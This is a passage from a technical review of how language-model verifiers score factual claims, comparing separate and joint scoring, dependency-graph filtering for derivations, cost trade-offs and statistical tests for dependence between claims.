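One example from the paper shows the same pattern. Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics on comprehension, factuality and readability. The answer scored 3, 3 and 4 out of 5 when the model judged the criteria separately, and 4, 2 and 4 when it judged them together. Two of the three grades changed, but the total was 10 both times.

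The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the whole list. The other items may have helped them understand what the checklist was meant to assess. The researchers' method, SARA, trained each model to reason about an item in a joint call as it would if it saw that item alone. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the match between separate and joint verdicts from 81.9% to 87.4%, but agreement with GPT-4.1 in joint calls fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Some of the context effects that training removed may have been useful. Agreement on items judged alone also fell, by 2.3 points, so the training may have done some general harm.

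GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, and the paper doesn't specify whether it judged the items separately or together. If it saw whole lists, some of the interference that affected the other models may have affected it too. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish helpful context from harmful interference, and that seeing related items may sometimes improve a verdict.

### A comparison with human labels and reruns

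Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) address two of these weaknesses in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by using human labels and rerunning the joint calls. They mainly study models like Jev, which return probabilities without writing any text. For comparison, they had three inexpensive language models judge 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, first one criterion at a time and then with all the criteria for a text in one call. The texts came from nine test sets, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by language learners.

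They then repeated about a tenth of the joint requests unchanged to measure how often verdicts change by chance alone. The "excess" in the table is how much more often verdicts differed between the two modes than between two identical joint runs, measured on the repeated texts.

| Model | Change in accuracy with joint judging | Verdicts that differ between modes | Verdicts that differ in a rerun | Excess (95% interval) |
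|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points (6.1 to 12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points (6.5 to 14.1) |

More than half of the apparent changes in verdict would probably have occurred even if the mode had stayed the same. A study that compares one separate run with one joint run and ignores variation between runs will overstate the effect of context. The excess over that variation is still clearly above zero for all three models. Part of it might have another cause, because the joint runs were done eight days after the separate ones and a provider could have changed its model in between.

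Accuracy changed little here too. The overall gains for Luna and Gemini came from one test set, the learner essays, where each model improved by about six points. Without the essays, the changes were −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all compatible with zero. Of the 27 combinations of model and test set, only the two essay gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

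Even the essay gains don't necessarily mean the models understood the essays better. Luna's grades were too low by an average of 1.28 levels in separate calls and 1.05 in joint calls. With joint calls, its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax and from 12% to 26% on vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. A change in how harshly the model graded each trait could be enough to produce this pattern.

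In the same study, judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many calls as judging them together, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from the models' output, which had to include an explanation for every criterion in either mode. Providers also charged less for instructions repeated in every call to Luna and DeepSeek. The ratio of 17 calls to one is therefore a poor estimate of how much money joint claim scoring saves.

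### Halo effects

Teachers who mark several qualities of an essay often let their general impression influence every mark, so a well-argued essay may get a generous grade for spelling. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A language model that grades all the qualities in one call might show the same effect.

Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using Portuguese school essays graded in five categories. The paper measures the halo effect as the average correlation between what remains of the five grades after a statistical model accounts for the quality of each essay, the harshness of each judge and the difficulty of each category. When six of the cheaper language models graded all five categories in one call, the median correlation was 0.31. When they graded each category in a separate call, the median was 0.16, and the correlation was lower for five of the six models.

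Scoring several qualities in one call can therefore make the scores correlate even when the qualities are uncorrelated. Anyone inferring dependence between claims from correlated joint scores would have to rule this out. Separate calls reduce the problem but don't remove it, because each call still uses the same essay and can misjudge it in a similar way.

Humans have the same weakness. Sunkavalli compared 11 language models with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On one set, the models' correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two humans' were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the models' ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the humans' were 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, but it used different essays and grading categories for the models and the humans. The correlations also depend on the statistical model used. When Sunkavalli analysed the human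 raters' grades without those of the language models, the humans' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved.

### Several unrelated questions in one prompt

Long before these studies, developers had put unrelated questions into one prompt to save money. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) tested this in *Batch Prompting* with Codex, an early OpenAI model, on ten sets of questions about arithmetic, common sense and language. Accuracy ranged from 4.0 points lower to 3.0 points higher than when the model was asked one question at a time, and was about 1 point lower on average. These figures use the best batch size for each set, so they somewhat overstate how well batching works. On four of the five sets that Cheng and colleagues examined more closely, accuracy dropped noticeably with six questions per prompt.

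Cheng and colleagues also grouped similar questions, in case the model could learn from one while answering the next. This didn't help, and on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 74.7% with random groups to 70.4% with similar ones. They suspect that mistakes in early answers spread to later ones, because the model has no correct answers to learn from within the batch.

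Newer models can handle far larger batches. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets, with between one and 1,000 tweets per prompt. For six of the models, accuracy was less than two points lower with 100 tweets per prompt than with one. They did not report how many individual classifications changed, so many could again have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right with little effect on accuracy.

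Asking several questions about the same text is closer to judging a checklist, and it was harder for the models. Pipal and colleagues increased the number of questions per tweet from one to 25, with 25 tweets per prompt. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven models and by 15.5 for the eighth. When background text replaced all but four of the questions, keeping the prompt the same length, the models did as well as they did with an ordinary four-question prompt. The decline therefore came from the number of questions, not the length of the prompt.

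When the models sorted tweets by topic, several of them became more accurate in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets gave the models a better idea of where one category ends and the next begins. Unrelated items can therefore provide useful information about how to use a scale, rather than only interfering with the verdict. In claim scoring, a long list might likewise help a verifier decide which claims deserve a 0.8 and which a 0.6.

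### How far checklist items resemble claims

Whether an answer meets a checklist requirement depends mainly on the answer's text, which the model reads whether it scores items separately or together, so the other items usually add little evidence. A claim's truth depends on facts outside the answer, and a model scoring claims separately doesn't see the rest of the answer. Scoring claims together therefore adds more potentially useful text than scoring checklist items together, and useful context may account for a larger share of the effect on verdicts.

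The effects of order seem more likely to carry over, because in both tasks a model writes one judgment after another in a single text. Their size is hard to predict. MACI's lists are longer than the ten items in the HealthBench test, and two of its verifiers have 70 billion parameters or more, over twice as many as Qwen3-32B. MACI also averages three verifiers, which would cancel some of the effect if order affected each of them differently. A factuality score can also shift slightly without changing what the filter removes, whereas any change to a yes-or-no verdict reverses it.

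### Whether verifiers use logical relations

If scoring claims together helps, an obvious place to look for the benefit is among claims that entail, repeat or contradict one another. But no published study appears to have tested this directly by having a language model score the same related claims from an answer both separately and together.

More evidence exists about separate questions. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested whether models give compatible verdicts on a statement and its negation, and on statements joined by "and" or "or". Llama-2-70B, for example, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Each question was a separate request, so the results don't show whether the model would still have contradicted itself if it had seen both.

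The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) covers two earlier systems that resolve such conflicts after the model has answered. BeliefBank stores a model's answers and uses a constraint solver to reverse those that clash with the rest. It can also include relevant earlier answers in the prompt when it asks the model further questions. ConCoRD generates several possible answers to each question and uses a separate measure of entailment and contradiction to choose a compatible set. Both systems use separate components to enforce consistency instead of relying on the model to achieve it by reading related statements together.

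In the closest thing to a direct test, Li and colleagues found that Jev, which writes no reasoning, gave linked statements probabilities that were no more coherent when the statements were in one request than when they were in separate requests.

Language models can find contradictions in a list when that is their only task, but they don't always resolve them correctly. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) gave seven models lists of about 30 claims containing a few inserted contradictions. The models had to return the largest set of claims that could all be true together. On lists made from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, at least 95% of the claims returned by each of six models belonged in the set, but these models kept only 60% to 93% of the claims they should have kept. The seventh, Claude Opus 4.6, did badly on both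 measures, although it was the best model on lists from another dataset.

Deleting too many claims lowered the models' scores. The VitaminC lists had 28 claims on average, and removing about four was enough to make them consistent. If a model had kept every claim, 86% of the kept claims would have been valid, and no valid claims would have been lost. On He and colleagues' combined measure, which accounts for both wrongly kept and wrongly deleted claims, this would have beaten six of the seven models, even though it leaves every contradiction in place.

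The models did better when He and colleagues had them check smaller groups. In their method, the model repeatedly checks whether part of the list is consistent, which narrows a conflict down to the few claims responsible, and one of those claims is then removed. With this method, every model kept at least 95% of the valid claims on VitaminC. Checking only pairs can miss conflicts. For example, any two of the claims "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cara" and "Cara is older than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot.

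Consistency is also an easier goal than truth, because the models got full credit for removing either of two contradictory claims, whereas a verifier has to work out which one is false. The models' tendency to delete too much suggests that a verifier scoring claims jointly might respond to a contradiction by lowering the scores of nearby true claims along with that of the false one.

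## When claims should be checked together

MACI's verifiers rely on general knowledge, so joint scoring adds only the wording of the other claims. The claims in an answer are more closely related when a verifier searches the web, because several claims often need the same evidence, and when the claims are steps in a calculation, because a step is hard to use without the steps it depends on.

### Claims that share evidence

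Many fact-checking programs search the web at least once for each claim. If an answer makes six claims about one person, the program may find the same page six times. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that several such programs made between 36 and 104 searches per answer, and that between 24% and 67% of the links were repeats. Storing the results of identical queries doesn't solve the problem, because the programs word each query differently.

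The paper's own system, EAVer, is a language model trained to check all the claims in an answer within one continuous text. It lists the claims and gives each one a confidence level (high, medium or low) and an entity key, a tag for the person, thing or event the claim is about. Claims with the same key form a group. If the model's confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them all without searching. If its confidence in any claim is lower, it searches for evidence for the whole group, writes a short memo of what it found, and then gives a verdict on each claim. The memo stays in the text, so the model can use it again for later claims.

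Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, and then removed one part of the system at a time. Their main measure is macro-F1. It combines the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of cases the model finds, once for supported claims and once for unsupported claims, and then averages the two scores. The rarer unsupported claims therefore count as much as the supported ones.

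| Version | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Tokens per answer | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.05 | 35.87% | 2,474 | 4.10 |
| Without grouping | 71.82 | 39.41% | 4,821 | 6.35 |
| Without skipping searches when confident | 72.19 | 36.07% | 4,058 | 7.65 |
| Without memos | 72.41 | 40.29% | 4,260 | 5.72 |

Without grouping, the model wrote and read almost twice as much text, searched more and still did worse. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging related claims together, because the extra searches meant the verdicts were based on different evidence. The model had also been trained on 1,447 demonstrations with grouped claims. Unless Zheng and colleagues retrained it for this test, it had to work in an unfamiliar format when the claims weren't grouped.

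In the last row, removing the memos but keeping the groups increased the share of unsupported claims accepted slightly more than removing the groups did. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the evidence available.

When claims share evidence, one mistake can also affect several verdicts. Zheng and colleagues give the example of checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can easily confuse the two years. If the wrong year ends up in a memo, every claim in the group that involves the date may get a wrong verdict. Grouping can therefore make a verifier's errors less frequent but more dependent on one another.

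The same paper roughly compares joint and separate checking with one model. GPT-4.1 judged each answer in a single call, without searching, and reached a macro-F1 of 70.7 on FaStFact-Bench. Four programs that used GPT-4.1 to check claims one by one with web searches reached 60.9 to 69.3. On another test set, the single call scored lower than the four programs, at 61.3 compared with 63.4 to 64.8. These scores cover only the claims that matched one in the reference list, so each method was graded on a different selection of claims. On FaStFact-Bench, the four programs split answers in ways that matched the list poorly.

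### Extracting and checking every claim in one call

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (*VeriFastScore*, 2025) went further and trained a model to split an answer into claims and check them all in one call. They started from an older program, VeriScore, which extracts claims sentence by sentence and then runs a separate search and check for each one. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to check them.

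VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the answer as a search query before splitting the answer into claims. It puts all the search results, more than 4,000 tokens, into one prompt with the answer. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B then writes every claim with a verdict.

The average time per answer fell from 104 seconds to 23. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the new program is 6.6 times as fast. These averages give a ratio of 4.5, but they may have averaged the ratios for individual answers instead. Part of the gain comes from VeriScore running its calls one after another, so running them in parallel would narrow the gap.

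VeriFastScore gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and left out 15%. Even so, the two programs' overall scores for an answer correlated at 0.80, and their average scores for different language models at 0.94.

VeriScore also supplied the training labels, so these figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than accuracy. The human labels in FaStFact-Bench are a better test. On that benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 65.0 for VeriFastScore and 60.9 for VeriScore. VeriFastScore accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, and VeriScore accepted 50%. A single call can evidently do as well as separate checks, but this may be largely due to training. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task with three worked examples and no training, its scores correlated at only 0.33 with VeriScore's, and it found no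 claims to check in 29% of the answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may need less training.

Access to the whole answer also changed the extracted claims. From a passage about James Joyce's story "Araby", VeriScore extracted the claim that the riverbank symbolises the protagonist's current position, without naming the story. VeriFastScore included the title, so its claim can be checked. But it sometimes joined unrelated parts of an answer into a causal claim that the answer never made.

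### Steps that rest on other steps

In a derivation, even a perfect score for every step is not enough to decide what to keep. Rubin-Toles and colleagues define an ordered list of claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ as coherently factual if

$$c_i \text{ is deducible from } P,\; T \text{ and } c_1, \dots, c_{i-1} \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $P$ is the question and $T$ is accepted background knowledge. What counts as background depends on the question. A solution may normally use the fact that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, but not when the task is to prove it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need an explanation for a child.

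One of their examples is a problem about how much John paid for physical therapy. He went twice a week for six weeks, each session lasted two hours, and each hour cost $125. The table shows the four steps of the solution, with invented scores.

| Step | Rests directly on | Score | Lowest score among the step and everything it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He went 6 × 2 = 12 times | the question | 0.90 | 0.90 |
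| 2. Each session cost 2 × 125 = 250 dollars | the question | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3. So he paid 250 × 12 = 3,000 dollars | steps 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4. The answer is 3,000 dollars | step 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A single-claim filter with a threshold of 0.70 keeps steps 1, 3 and 4 and drops step 2. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter did this to the real solution. Every remaining step is true, so the answer counts as a success by the usual definition of coverage. But readers now have to work out for themselves where the figure of 250 dollars came from.

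The product rule can make the same mistake. From the highest score down, the running products are 0.95, 0.855, 0.684 and 0.410. If we ignore the random step, a threshold of 0.60 again keeps every step except the second. Joint scoring doesn't prevent this unless it happens to raise the score of step 2, because the rule for keeping claims ignores what each claim depends on.

### Filtering over a dependency graph

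To fix this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a dependency graph for each solution. The model received the question and all the claims in one call and listed which other claims each claim relies on. They prompted it to include these links even when a step is wrong, so that a step based on an error is linked to that error.

The filter first removes every claim on the wrong side of the threshold. It then removes any remaining claim that has lost something it rests on, directly or through other steps. In terms of scores, this is the same as replacing each score $s_i$ with

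$$\tilde{s}_i = \min\{s_j : j = i \text{ or } c_i \text{ rests on } c_j\}$$

and applying the threshold to the result. The last column of the table contains these values. At 0.70 the filter keeps only step 1, and at 0.60 it keeps all four steps. No threshold keeps the conclusion without its premise.

The first of these results shows that requiring coherence can remove much of a solution, because one low score removes everything that follows from it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reduce this problem by also using the graph in the scoring. They average a step's own score with the median score of the steps that depend on it, on the idea that a premise deserves more trust if the conclusions drawn from it look reliable. In the example, this raises step 2's score from 0.60 to 0.74, and a threshold of 0.70 then keeps the whole solution.

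Calibration works as before, except that an answer now passes only if its kept claims are coherently factual. Coverage is guaranteed to reach the target even if the graphs are poor, as long as the calibration labels correctly record which sets of steps are coherent. Such labels take a lot of work, since an annotator may have to judge many subsets of the same solution. Annotators can instead label each step once and rely on the graph for the rest, but then the quality of the graph matters. On mathematics problems, calibrating with these simpler labels still gave the intended coverage when annotators judged the filtered solutions directly.

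GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. The graph filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coverage and nearly 90% of them at 85% coverage. The single-claim filter fell short of its targets under the stricter definition. Running that filter and then deleting every step with a missing premise made the solutions coherent, but it overshot the target and so removed more text than necessary.

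Coherent solutions were also easier to check. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4o filtered solutions and asked whether they contained an error. It reported a nonexistent error in 17% of the solutions from the graph filter and 32% of those from the single-claim filter. They also had a model complete the filtered solutions. When the model had no filtered steps to build on, 28% of its answers contained an error. The rate was 10% when it built on steps from the 95% graph filter and 26% with steps from the 95% single-claim filter.

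All of this depends on a usable graph. The researchers checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand, and all ten met their requirements, but only four of ten from Llama-3.1-70B did. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions. When they tried the method on biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, in which a claim indirectly rests on itself. A dependency graph captures how claims are reasoned from one another, but their labels can also depend on each other in ways the graph doesn't capture.

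### Learning better scores for the graph

This method scores each step by how often it recurs in five alternative solutions, which works badly for a correct but unusual approach. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a solution with twelve correct steps that uses Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. The model rarely chose this approach again, so key steps scored zero and the graph filter deleted all twelve.

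In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a model to produce better scores. The usual training methods make small adjustments and measure their effect. This doesn't work with the original filter, because a small change in a score usually changes nothing and occasionally removes a whole chain of steps. So during training, the researchers replaced the filter's keep-or-remove decisions with gradual ones. Each claim is kept to a degree between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 if anything the claim depends on is nearly removed. After training, they used the new scores in the original filter, so the coverage guarantee still applies.

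The scoring model is a logistic regression with 30 features, including how often a step recurs, whether it fits the steps it depends on, and its position in the graph. It kept nine of the twelve steps in the Vieta solution. The next table gives results for 202 MATH problems, whose solutions averaged 7.3 claims.

| Coverage target | Claims kept, original scores | Claims kept, learned scores | Coverage, original | Coverage, learned |
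|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 97.09% | 96.55% |
| 95% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 94.85% | 95.55% |
| 92% | 2.31 | 3.69 | 91.82% | 94.14% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.68% | 89.64% |

At the 97% target, the filter kept 2.4 times as many claims, although coverage fell slightly short. It still kept fewer than two steps per solution, which is too few to follow most derivations. The gains at 95% and 92% are more convincing because coverage was also higher.

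At the 90% target, the original scores kept about 46% of the claims here and almost 80% in the earlier paper. The two percentages aren't comparable because a newer model wrote these solutions and different annotators labelled them.

On FELM, a set of shorter problems from several fields, the gains were smaller, and at some targets the original scores kept more. Hittesdorf and colleagues also warn that their model relies heavily on how well connected a step is, so it may fail on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

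### What each mode costs

For ordinary factual claims, the choice also depends on price and speed. The example here uses one verifier and an answer with 17 claims, about the average in MACI's medical sample. It assumes that the instructions and question take 400 tokens, each claim takes 20, and the verifier writes 100 tokens of reasoning and scoring per claim. It also assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token and that the verifier writes 100 tokens per second. The middle column assumes four groups of at most five claims, plus a short call to form them.

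| | Separate | Four groups | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Input tokens | 7,140 | 2,680 | 740 |
| Output tokens | 1,700 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Price relative to joint | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Writing time, with calls in parallel where possible | 1 second | 6 seconds | 17 seconds |

Separate scoring uses almost ten times as many input tokens but costs only 1.7 times as much, because the verifier writes the same amount in either mode. Rao and Callison-Burch measured similar ratios, from 1.2 to 1.8, for checklists. Separate scoring is also much faster if the provider allows enough calls at once.

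Search results can add far more input tokens to separate scoring than to joint scoring. If every call included the 4,000 tokens of evidence in a VeriFastScore prompt, separate scoring would need 68,000 additional input tokens, compared with 4,000 for joint scoring. A program can avoid this by giving each claim only its own search results, but it must then repeat any page that several claims need.

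Calls also fail sometimes, for instance when the model leaves out a bracket and the program can't read the output. If 1% of calls fail, both modes lose an average of 0.17 scores per answer. With separate scoring, about 16% of answers lose at least one score, and repeating a failed call takes little compute. With joint scoring, only 1% of answers are affected, but each loses all 17 scores. In practice, a long output probably fails more often than a short one. For example, Llama-3.1-70B did not reliably produce dependency tables of the right size in the work by Rubin-Toles and colleagues.

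A more dangerous failure is a list that the program can read but that is missing one claim, because the program may then attach every later score to the wrong claim. Noh and colleagues' output format numbers the claims, so a program can detect such gaps.

To save output tokens, developers might skip the written scores and use the probability that the model assigns to "yes" or "no". Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that this doesn't work well with JSON, a format that programs can read easily, because at least 99.4% of the probabilities were above 0.999, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They also found that having the model pick out the claims and check each in turn within one call was between 0.2 and 10 percentage points more accurate than asking for one overall verdict. A joint prompt should therefore probably ask for a separate check of every claim, even though this makes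 the output longer.

### Choosing a mode

Separate scoring suits answers whose claims are self-contained and concern different things, such as a list of countries with their capitals. The other claims in such a list add little when the model checks any one of them, and separate calls prevent them from interfering. Separate scoring also suits applications where a reader is waiting for the result.

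Joint scoring is more useful when an answer is short, its claims are about one obscure person or event, and several of them need the same evidence. It can also reveal a mix-up like the one between the two Dick Hanleys.

Derivations need a filter that keeps premises and conclusions together. The scores can still come from separate calls, since the filter applies the dependency graph after scoring.

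For long answers, checking claims in groups is a compromise between checking each one separately and checking them all together. The verifier still sees the claims most likely to matter to one another, and a mistake or failed call affects only one group. EAVer is only a partial example because it handles its groups one after another in a single text, so earlier groups can still influence later ones. Separate calls for each group would prevent that, but the model could then reuse a memo only if the program copied it into the next prompt.

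The groups have to fit the answer. Grouping by entity key would hardly divide the arthritis answer, because most of its claims are about reactive arthritis. Sorting them into causes, symptoms and recovery would be more useful. But in a biography, sorting by topic could put Hanley's year of birth in one group and his death in another, which would hide the mix-up again. A simple precaution is to give every group the claims that identify the subject, which adds perhaps 20 tokens to each group.

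## How to measure dependence between claims directly

Testing for dependence doesn't require a joint call. Noh and colleagues already had most of the data needed, which is thousands of answers with a score and a label for each claim. Four of the five tests below use only that data. The other changes the neighbouring claims, so it needs new calls to the verifier.

The label tests measure the dependence between claims that remains after accounting for the scores. They check both premises of the MACI assumption at once when claims are scored separately, but only the label premise when claims are scored jointly and the scores make full use of the text.

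### Counting the answers without errors

If the claims are independent and the scores are right, the product of an answer's scores, averaged over many answers, should match the share of answers with no false claims:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\prod_{i=1}^{N_a} Y_{ai} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\prod_{i=1}^{N_a} s_{ai}.$$

Here $a$ indexes the answers, $i$ indexes the claims within an answer, and the product of labels on the left is 1 only if every claim is true.

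Suppose 500 answers have ten claims each, all scored 0.90. If the claims were independent, we would expect $0.9^{10}$, or 34.9%, of the answers to be entirely true, with a standard error of about two percentage points. If 60% are labeled entirely true, chance can't explain the gap, and the errors must be concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if the claims were independent.

This holds only if the scores are very well calibrated, because multiplying them compounds small errors. If the verifier is too cautious and the claims are really true 95% of the time, ten independent claims would also all be true $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the time. An overconfident verifier can hide dependence. If it gives 0.95 to claims that are true 90% of the time, it also predicts 60%, so clustered errors would look independent. Researchers should first recalibrate the scores on separate answers.

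Published figures are enough for a crude version of this test. Noh and colleagues applied a filter based on repeated sampling to biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The filter kept 97% of the claims, about 26 per biography, and 12% of the filtered biographies had no false claims. If the claims were independent and equally likely to be true, about 92% of them would have to be true to produce that result. The real share is probably much lower. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses 157 biographies by ChatGPT in which human annotators found support for only 62% of the claims. At that rate, if claims were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 biographies with 26 claims would have no false claims.

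The two sets differ in people and labels, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. The errors clearly cluster, perhaps only because ChatGPT is much more accurate about famous people than about obscure ones.

### When difficulty looks like dependence

Suppose a model writes about familiar topics in half of its answers and gets every claim right. In the other half, the topics are obscure, and each claim is true 80% of the time, independently of the rest. A verifier that can't tell the topics apart gives every claim 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated, but with ten claims per answer the share of entirely true answers is

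$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8^{10} = 0.554,$$

well above the 0.349 that the product of its scores predicts. A second verifier that recognises the topics gives 1.0 to the claims in one half and 0.8 to those in the other. Its average product is exactly 0.554.

The same labels are dependent given only the first verifier's scores but independent given the second's. The product rule therefore gives wrong probabilities with the first verifier, and a developer can't dismiss the gap as "only difficulty". But the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is differences in difficulty, the developer needs better scores, for instance from a verifier that detects obscure topics. Two claims about a clinical trial that may not exist can remain dependent even with an excellent verifier, so the filter needs some way to link them.

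### Correlating what the scores miss

The residual of a claim is its label minus its score, $r_{ai} = Y_{ai} - s_{ai}$. A true claim scored 0.90 has a residual of 0.10, and a false one has −0.90. If the scores capture everything that the claims in an answer have in common, the residuals of two claims from the same answer are uncorrelated. The correlation over all such pairs is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_a \sum_{i<j} r_{ai}\, r_{aj}}{\sum_a \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{s_{ai}(1-s_{ai})\,s_{aj}(1-s_{aj})}}.$$

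The correlation is 0.11 for the first verifier above and 0 for the second. Although 0.11 is small, it goes with a rise from 35% to 55% in the share of entirely true answers, because it applies to all 45 pairs of claims in each answer.

Comparing pairs of claims can also help separate general difficulty from a more specific cause. An obscure topic affects every pair in an answer to a similar degree, while an invented trial affects only the claims about that trial. If pairs about the same trial, person or event are much more correlated than other pairs from the same answer, general difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

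Subtracting each answer's average residual to remove difficulty makes even independent claims negatively correlated. The subtraction forces the residuals in an answer to add up to zero, which produces a correlation of about $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ claims, or −0.06 for 17 claims.

Labelling errors can also create correlation. If a MedLFQA reference answer leaves out recovery, the labelling model may mark several true claims about recovery as false, and their residuals will all be negative.

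### Revealing some of the labels

This test follows the definition of label dependence most closely. Researchers predict a claim's label from the question and the text, then reveal the labels of some other claims, $Y_R$, and predict it again. The average gain, in bits, is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \Pr(Y_j \mid P, C, Y_R) - \log_2 \Pr(Y_j \mid P, C)\big].$$

If the probabilities are correct, the gain is zero when the labels are independent given the text, and positive when the revealed labels help predict the others. For the two claims about a trial that is real in 90% of cases, revealing one label determines the other, which gives a gain of 0.47 bits. The gain is smaller in the example with familiar and obscure topics. Revealing five true labels raises the first verifier's probability for the next claim from 0.90 to 0.95, while revealing a single false label lowers it to 0.80.

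Nobody knows the correct probabilities, so researchers would fit a predictor, such as a logistic regression on the claim's score and the share of revealed claims that are true. They would have to test it on new answers, because an extra input nearly always improves the fit on the answers used to fit it. Topic difficulty is again the main confounder, because even a few labels indicate how much the model knew about the topic. Comparing trials that reveal a related claim with trials that reveal an unrelated claim from the same answer would show how much of the improvement in prediction depends on the claims being related.

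Researchers could also tell the verifier in the prompt that one claim is false, then ask it about another. King and colleagues' unused estimator relies on such questions. But a language model may lower its scores just because the prompt mentions an error, so the experiment needs a control prompt that says a claim from a different answer is false. It also needs labels that were assigned one claim at a time, which MedLFQA's labels were not.

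### Changing the neighbouring claims

Here the researcher keeps the question and the claim fixed, replaces the list $C$ with a changed list $C'$, and records the change in score:

$$\Delta_i = s_i(P, C') - s_i(P, C).$$

This measures context effects, so it bears on the text premise and on interference. It requires no labels.

| Change to the list | Change in score for an ideal verifier | A likely cause of any other result |
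|---|---|---|
| Add a paraphrase of the claim | none | the verifier counts repetition as evidence |
| Add a claim that contradicts it | none if the verifier knows the answer, usually a fall if it doesn't | the verifier ignores the conflict or blames the wrong claim |
| Add an ordinary claim about something else | almost none | interference |
| Shuffle the list | none | interference |

Researchers should record the changes claim by claim and compare them with the changes between two identical calls, as Rao and Callison-Burch did for checklists. Like the similar retention in the MACI experiment, a result of zero is weak evidence about whether the claims are independent.

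One published comparison suggests that context can help with factual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports how well three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separate true from false claims with and without context. The measure is the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one. Across three datasets, context raised this chance by 3.2 percentage points on average and 8.7 at most, and never lowered it. But the context was either the passage that contained the claim or the prompt that produced it, so some of the gain may come from knowing the question, which MACI's verifiers always receive.

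### Checking whether the lowest safe thresholds are uniform

The uniformity lemma supplies the last test. If the scores are true probabilities and the claims are independent, the answers' lowest safe thresholds, or conformity scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $\hat F(t)$ be the share of answers whose threshold is at most $t$. The largest departure from an even spread is

$$D = \sup_{0 \le t \le 1} \big|\hat F(t) - t\big|.$$

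With 500 answers, a $D$ above 0.06 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The calculation has to include the random step and the imaginary false claim at the end of each answer, and use the product rule from the theory instead of the complement rule in the paper's appendix.

In the earlier example, the two claims about the trial are each scored 0.90. Both are true in 90% of answers, and the thresholds for those answers spread over the range from 0 to 0.81. Both are false in the other 10%, where the thresholds lie between 0.90 and 1. No thresholds fall between 0.81 and 0.90, where 9% would fall if the claims were independent, so $D$ is 0.09. The gap's location is also informative, because it corresponds to answers in which exactly one claim is false.

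An uneven spread of thresholds can also come from miscalibrated scores or from differences in difficulty. An even spread doesn't prove independence either, since overconfidence and positive dependence push the thresholds in opposite directions and can offset each other. Still, Noh and colleagues compute all of these thresholds during calibration, so plotting them in a histogram would have taken almost no extra work.

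### How clustering reduces the information in a dataset

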